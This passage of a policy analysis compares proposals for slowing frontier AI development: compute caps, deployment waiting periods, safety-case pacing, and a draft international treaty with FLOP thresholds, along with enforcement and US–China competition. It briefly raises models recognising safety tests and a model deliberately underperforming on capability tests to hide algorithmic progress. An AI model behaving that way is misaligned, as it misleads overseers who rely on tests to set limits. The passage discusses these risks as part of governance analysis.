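The figures for the waits and the pre-training delay are medians. Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60–90-day wait are very uncertain, and he considers it generous to assume that the wait would cover every small improvement. He thinks the estimate for the pre-training delay is slightly too low.

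The waits have a modest effect because most research can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model as Lifland and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is longer than a single waiting period because every new generation of AI has to wait in turn. This result is not independent support for Lifland's, because any error in the underlying forecast would affect both.

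Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with an estimate that six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks, but the overall delay would be short because experiments, post-training and rival companies' work would continue. Of the measures in the table, only the 15% cap comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

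### Fixed limits or a case for safety

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about what the government should measure. Amodei would restrict models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Lifland argues for a cap on research compute now. He and his colleagues have written that pacing based on safety cases is not the right method at present, although they listed it as the ideal in August.

A compute cap is easier to check than a safety case, but a company could still evade it. In the fuller version of their plan, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, admit that their basic auditing method would not hold up against companies with a strong reason to cheat. A company could run experiments on outside computers that it did not report, or mislabel capabilities research. It could also train on its conversations with customers, so that compute used to serve them helped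 improve the next model.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which would recover almost three months of the year's delay. They also want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. If 5% of the compute in that category was mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

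A waiting period requires less sorting of research into categories. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a rule that an auditor could enforce mostly by checking dates. Before using a saved version of a model for anything beyond safety tests, the company would send the auditor a digital fingerprint of its weights and then wait. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to find. The company could continue training the model during the wait. The auditor could release a particular version early to deal with a specific emergency.

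The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its waiting period. A company could not avoid it by splitting a large improvement into small ones, since the auditor would add them up. But someone would still have to decide what "substantially" means and verify that no researcher had used the model early.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, rates compute caps as about as good as deployment lags, which limit the models used for research, or slightly better. It treats combining the two as ideal, since caps slow research immediately and deployment lags have more lasting effects.

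Limits tied to safety require the most contested judgements. Assessors would have to estimate how likely a new model is to escape control or help an attacker, and the model may recognise the tests they use. A company would try to present a good safety case whether or not its model was safe. Lifland accepts that such disputes are unavoidable if the government can block training, but he still supports giving it that power because he does not trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

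The advantage of a safety case is that a company could move faster by making its model safer, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. A cap also does not ensure that companies use the extra time well, which is why the August version set aside a minimum share for safety research.

In Gan's account of this trade-off, a fixed limit on compute determines when new abilities arrive, but the risk depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling limits the risk and makes the arrival date depend on that productivity instead. In Gan's example, a ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the model assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that promised both a low risk and a short delay might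 be unable to keep its promise.

Slowing down could even increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum compute shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. All of these results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unrestricted takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, so they are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting the risk.

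A risk ceiling might also have no effect until very late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the risk first exceeds the ceiling after 13 months, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Assessors could approve a company's work for a year and then have only weeks to recognise that the risk was rising steeply. Even people who would prefer to regulate by safety case therefore have a good reason to put a fixed limit in place first.

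Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises the further possibility of taking the extra compute for safety research from customers. In the paper's model, doing so early cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. If this held in practice, a government could gain much of the benefit without slowing development, although customers would get less service. The government would need good evidence that safety research reduces risk as quickly as the model assumes.

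### Whether pacing has a workable definition

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that governments may soon want to slow AI down but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Opponents can therefore misrepresent what supporters want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. He would use all three in sequence. He considers input limits easy to measure but fairly easy to game.

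The November proposals partly address his point because 15% of compute and 60 days are definite figures, but the terms around them are less definite. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot sharply define capabilities research, and someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" or when safety has improved enough under Amodei's wording. A company facing a penalty would dispute these terms in court.

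Leicht warns that politicians frightened by rapid progress will not wait for a better definition. They might shut down a company or ban new models outright. This is a reason to prepare the auditing system early, even if nobody yet agrees on when to impose a cap. Larsen and Dean similarly argue that audited disclosure would help enforce almost any limit and would let companies that slow down voluntarily prove it.

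### Whether China would catch up

The main objection to slowing US companies is that Chinese ones would overtake them. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, according to Gan, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped. A year's delay could therefore eliminate the lead.

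Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies depend on American work. The argument is weaker once they have nearly caught up, because they then have little left to copy.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important US advantage is computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed increases less than proportionally with compute, the 3.5-fold advantage might make the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies'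 models are equally good. The United States could then give up some of its current lead and still stay ahead.

Whether this works depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose the American company has 3.5 units of compute and the Chinese company has one. A 15% cap leaves the American company 0.525 units for capabilities research. The Chinese company would have about the same (0.5) if it spent half its compute on research, and slightly more (0.64) if it spent 64%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. To keep twice the research compute of a Chinese company that spent half, as Parrack suggests the United States could, the cap would have to be about 29%. By the earlier calculation, a 29% cap would gain about seven months instead of a year.

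Parrack considers the objection that the comparison would change if Chinese companies pooled their compute while American companies competed with one another. Three Chinese companies of this size would together have nearly as much compute as the American one before any cap. The American advantage also depends on export controls, which smuggling and rented data centres have weakened. Amodei wants Congress to strengthen them, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose.

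Parrack makes two further arguments that do not depend on the compute ratio. A lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the models, so time spent on security protects the lead. Rushing can also cause delays, as it did at OpenAI, which lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, slowing down would lose less time than it appears to, but a 15% cap would probably still lose more time than it saved.

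Lifland doubts that any domestic slowdown could be long enough, though he reads Amodei as believing that one could be enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

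## A draft treaty that caps training compute

Lifland would use a US pause to open talks with China on an international slowdown. Such talks could start from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades. The MIRI researchers accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet.

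### What the draft would limit

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but below these limits | Needs approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

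The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer who trained on 10 trillion tokens could build a model with at most

N = 10^24 / (6 × 10^13) ≈ 17 billion parameters

The separate limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could prevent large modifications. The limit is fairly tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a fifth of that went to post-training, as Erben and colleagues report, R1's post-training used eight times the compute the draft would allow. The limit applies to each run, so negotiators would also have to decide whether several runs on one model count together.

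Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a registered facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. It is still far stricter than the US limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

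### Why 10^24 and 10^22

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but by the time a model turned out to be dangerous, it might be impossible to contain. Forecasts do not solve this problem. Developers can use small training runs to predict a larger one's loss, but MIRI, in a post explaining the thresholds, points out that loss is hard to convert into real abilities. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

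The 10^24 FLOP threshold is therefore a guess with a safety margin. In 2025, models slightly above it, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, did not seem dangerous to the drafters. They set the threshold a little lower to allow for better algorithms by the time the treaty took effect, which they imagined would be one to two years later. MIRI calls this a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods available before the agreement. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

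The draft appeared a year ago. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the range Barnett cites, then 10^24 FLOP can now produce abilities that took between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP then. The lower figure matches the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, and the upper one exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The margin may already be gone, so by the drafters' reasoning, negotiators might have to start with a lower cap.

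The 10^22 threshold has a more practical basis. Models of that size had seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The drafters also matched it to the limit on clusters. In a week at their peak 16-bit speed (989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15), 16 H100s could perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP

which is close to 10^22. No real training run achieves full speed, and at half speed it would take about two weeks. The draft gives 7.3 days because it assumes half speed but also 8-bit numbers, which double the number of operations per second. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could therefore easily cross the monitoring threshold, but would have to be very patient to break the ban.

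### Restrictions on research

A cap on compute would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly raise general abilities or cut the compute needed to reach them, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

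Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of progress at the slowest rate Barnett cites.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff by the drafters' estimate, so such monitoring may be feasible for research that resembles today's. But a new approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors could easily miss it.

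### Evidence after the cap takes effect

The draft requires a developer to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and to give officials supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The coalition's technical body could then examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

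Tests of these smaller models would also show whether the cap was still low enough. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performed as well as earlier ones trained with 10^24, that would mean algorithms had improved despite the restrictions. The draft does not specify how far the cap should then move, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest a method that could help determine this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They would use a broad set of tests to detect when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute, and adjust the threshold accordingly. They would not use capability tests to trigger a pause, because a test can miss a danger nobody has thought of.

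In its simplest form, the adjustment would be

new cap = old cap × (compute needed now / compute needed before)

Suppose a certain score used to take 8 × 10^23 FLOP and a new model reaches it with 2 × 10^23. The cap would fall by the same factor, from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method uses tests to compare models, which they do fairly well, rather than to prove that a model is safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues would still add a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. A model that deliberately did badly on them would make algorithms look less efficient than they were.

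Under the draft, test results would not change the cap automatically. The head of the technical body could change it at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Even excellent evidence that the cap was too high could therefore produce only a month of stricter limits if one government disagreed. A two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's would still require both votes on a two-member council, and neither government is likely to let other countries outvote it.

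The same veto would make the cap hard to lift. Scher and colleagues suggest that training could resume once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments could control misuse and the spread of models. World leaders might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before allowing it. A single, globally monitored project would then develop more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, including how broad the expert agreement must be.

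Like the 2025 superintelligence statement, these conditions put the burden of proof on those who want to train. The cap would leave researchers only existing models and small new ones to study. The drafters think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They reject a short pause in which AI does the alignment research, because early systems may be neither capable enough to solve the problem nor safe enough to trust with it.

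### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27

Miotti (2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and the text of that treaty also set its moratorium at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's later plan with several co-authors, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years but sets its cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre proposes the same cap in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

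Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in these plans. The last column below, added here, shows how long a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take to reach each cap, under the same assumptions as the 16-chip example.

| Proposal | Ban above | Lighter rules from | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 4 months |
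| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 | 32 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 | 32 years |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling, so their figure is less firm than the others.

The proposals differ mainly in what they expect the cap to do. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was larger than any training run at the time, and would adjust it as people learned more. The cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence while leaving existing products alone. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent other dangerous systems unless it is quite low, and would handle those through licensing and strict legal liability. *A Narrow Path* similarly combines its cap with direct bans on abilities such as self-improvement. Both plans assume that superintelligence needs much more compute than current models and that regulators can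 manage systems below the cap, but Scher and colleagues are not confident of either assumption.

Algorithmic progress could erase the difference between the caps. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP now will take 10^24 in about six years. At sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take 20 months. A strict cap without limits on research would eventually permit what a loose one permits today. Aguirre acknowledges that the cap might have to fall, or might become largely irrelevant.

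The strict cap is also much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Either would be hard to identify from above, and the 1,000-chip site could break the 10^24 ban in less than two weeks. Sales records would help, but on the order of a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s, and it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the thresholds.

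### How governments could lose the ability to act

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if a government delays a cap because it is unsure of the danger, it may not be able to impose one later. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the option, in four groups.

| Group | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggling, hidden data centres, chip factories in more countries | With difficulty |
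| Thresholds | Better algorithms, training spread over many small clusters | Almost impossible for algorithms, difficult for spread-out training |
| Dangerous models | Training, theft or release of a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Economic dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, conflict between the US and China | Difficult for dependence and conflict, easier for the others |

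These problems reinforce one another. Smuggled chips matter more as algorithms improve, because each hidden cluster can then train a more capable model. Small hidden clusters also matter more once a dangerous model exists that they could run. Restrictions aimed at human researchers would fail if a model could do AI research.

In the earlier example, waiting a year for better evidence was worthwhile only if a later restriction could still avert more than a third of the harm. Barnett argues that this share is falling and that nobody can tell how fast. There are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model will be the first that can drive AI research by itself.

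The list of mechanisms is convincing, but Barnett does not estimate how likely each one is or when it would take effect. A later agreement might also be easier to verify if someone developed secure monitoring devices built into chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take two to five years.

The strongest recent evidence for urgency concerns AI research. Barnett's plan allows people to keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Its definition of catastrophically dangerous includes models that could substantially help build dangerous ones. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, running existing models might already be an important source of danger that a cap on training alone would miss.

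### Objections to a cap

The draft is supported largely by expert opinion and examples of misbehaviour by current models, yet it is worded as if the danger were established. Under its terms, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Members could respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The Executive Council would review these actions, but members would not need its approval first. A false alarm could therefore start a war, which is far worse than the delays and lost income that false alarms usually cause.

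Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI and investors would lose money. Existing models would remain available, and the coalition could allow training above 10^24 FLOP in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. But general-purpose models would largely stop improving. A cap that lasted for decades would delay much of the gain in life expectancy that the LEAP experts forecast.

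The inspections would also give governments new power over researchers and companies. The drafters reply that the current path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence. This argument supports the treaty only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence. Aguirre, whose plan relies on controls built into chips, admits that the plan looks a lot like nationalising computing power, but he considers it safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI software.

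Other countries would have to accept rules that the United States and China could change without them. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that *A Narrow Path* makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party states such as China, including that their regulators are independent of political leaders. Scher and colleagues rely less on independent regulators, since American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's facilities.

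Countries that refuse to sign are the hardest problem. The drafters estimate that a US pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They would have members deny chips to non-members and use force if that failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb despite sanctions. Even one such failure would defeat an agreement on superintelligence. Aguirre gives a more cautious example of how to start, in which the United States would pause runs above 10^27 FLOP before other countries did and could lift the pause if they did not follow.

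### Building the ability to restrict without using it

Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, develop ways to verify what chips are doing, require developers to report dangerous abilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He does not ask them to cap training now, so companies could keep training while governments take these steps.

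Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres could start immediately. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds no technical obstacle to either. It rates location tracking and usage limits built into chips as far from ready, which is a reason to begin work on them before they are needed. It also describes a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has caused substantial harm. They would then have to handle an emergency and build a monitoring system at almost the same time.

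Preparation needs much less evidence than a cap because it costs less and leaves the decision open. In the earlier example, half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 9% and half at 1%, and restricting training at once was worth $50 billion. Suppose that without preparation, a restriction imposed a year later would avert only 20% of the harm. It would not be worth its cost even if the worried experts proved right, so waiting would be worth nothing. If preparation raised that share to 40%, waiting would be worth

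0.5 × (0.09 × 0.4 × $10,000 billion − $200 billion) = $80 billion

Preparing and then waiting would be better than restricting immediately if the preparation cost less than $30 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who opposes a cap today might still pay for the ability to impose one later.

Preparation has risks, however. A government could use a chip register to favour friendly companies, or a remote off-switch to silence critics. Moving chips into a few known sites would also make them easier for a rival to attack, which the treaty's drafters count as an advantage because it helps enforcement. A country might therefore refuse to register its chips until its rivals did the same. A country's own law could authorise the register now but require a new finding of danger, with its own vote and expiry date, before officials could use the register to stop a training run.
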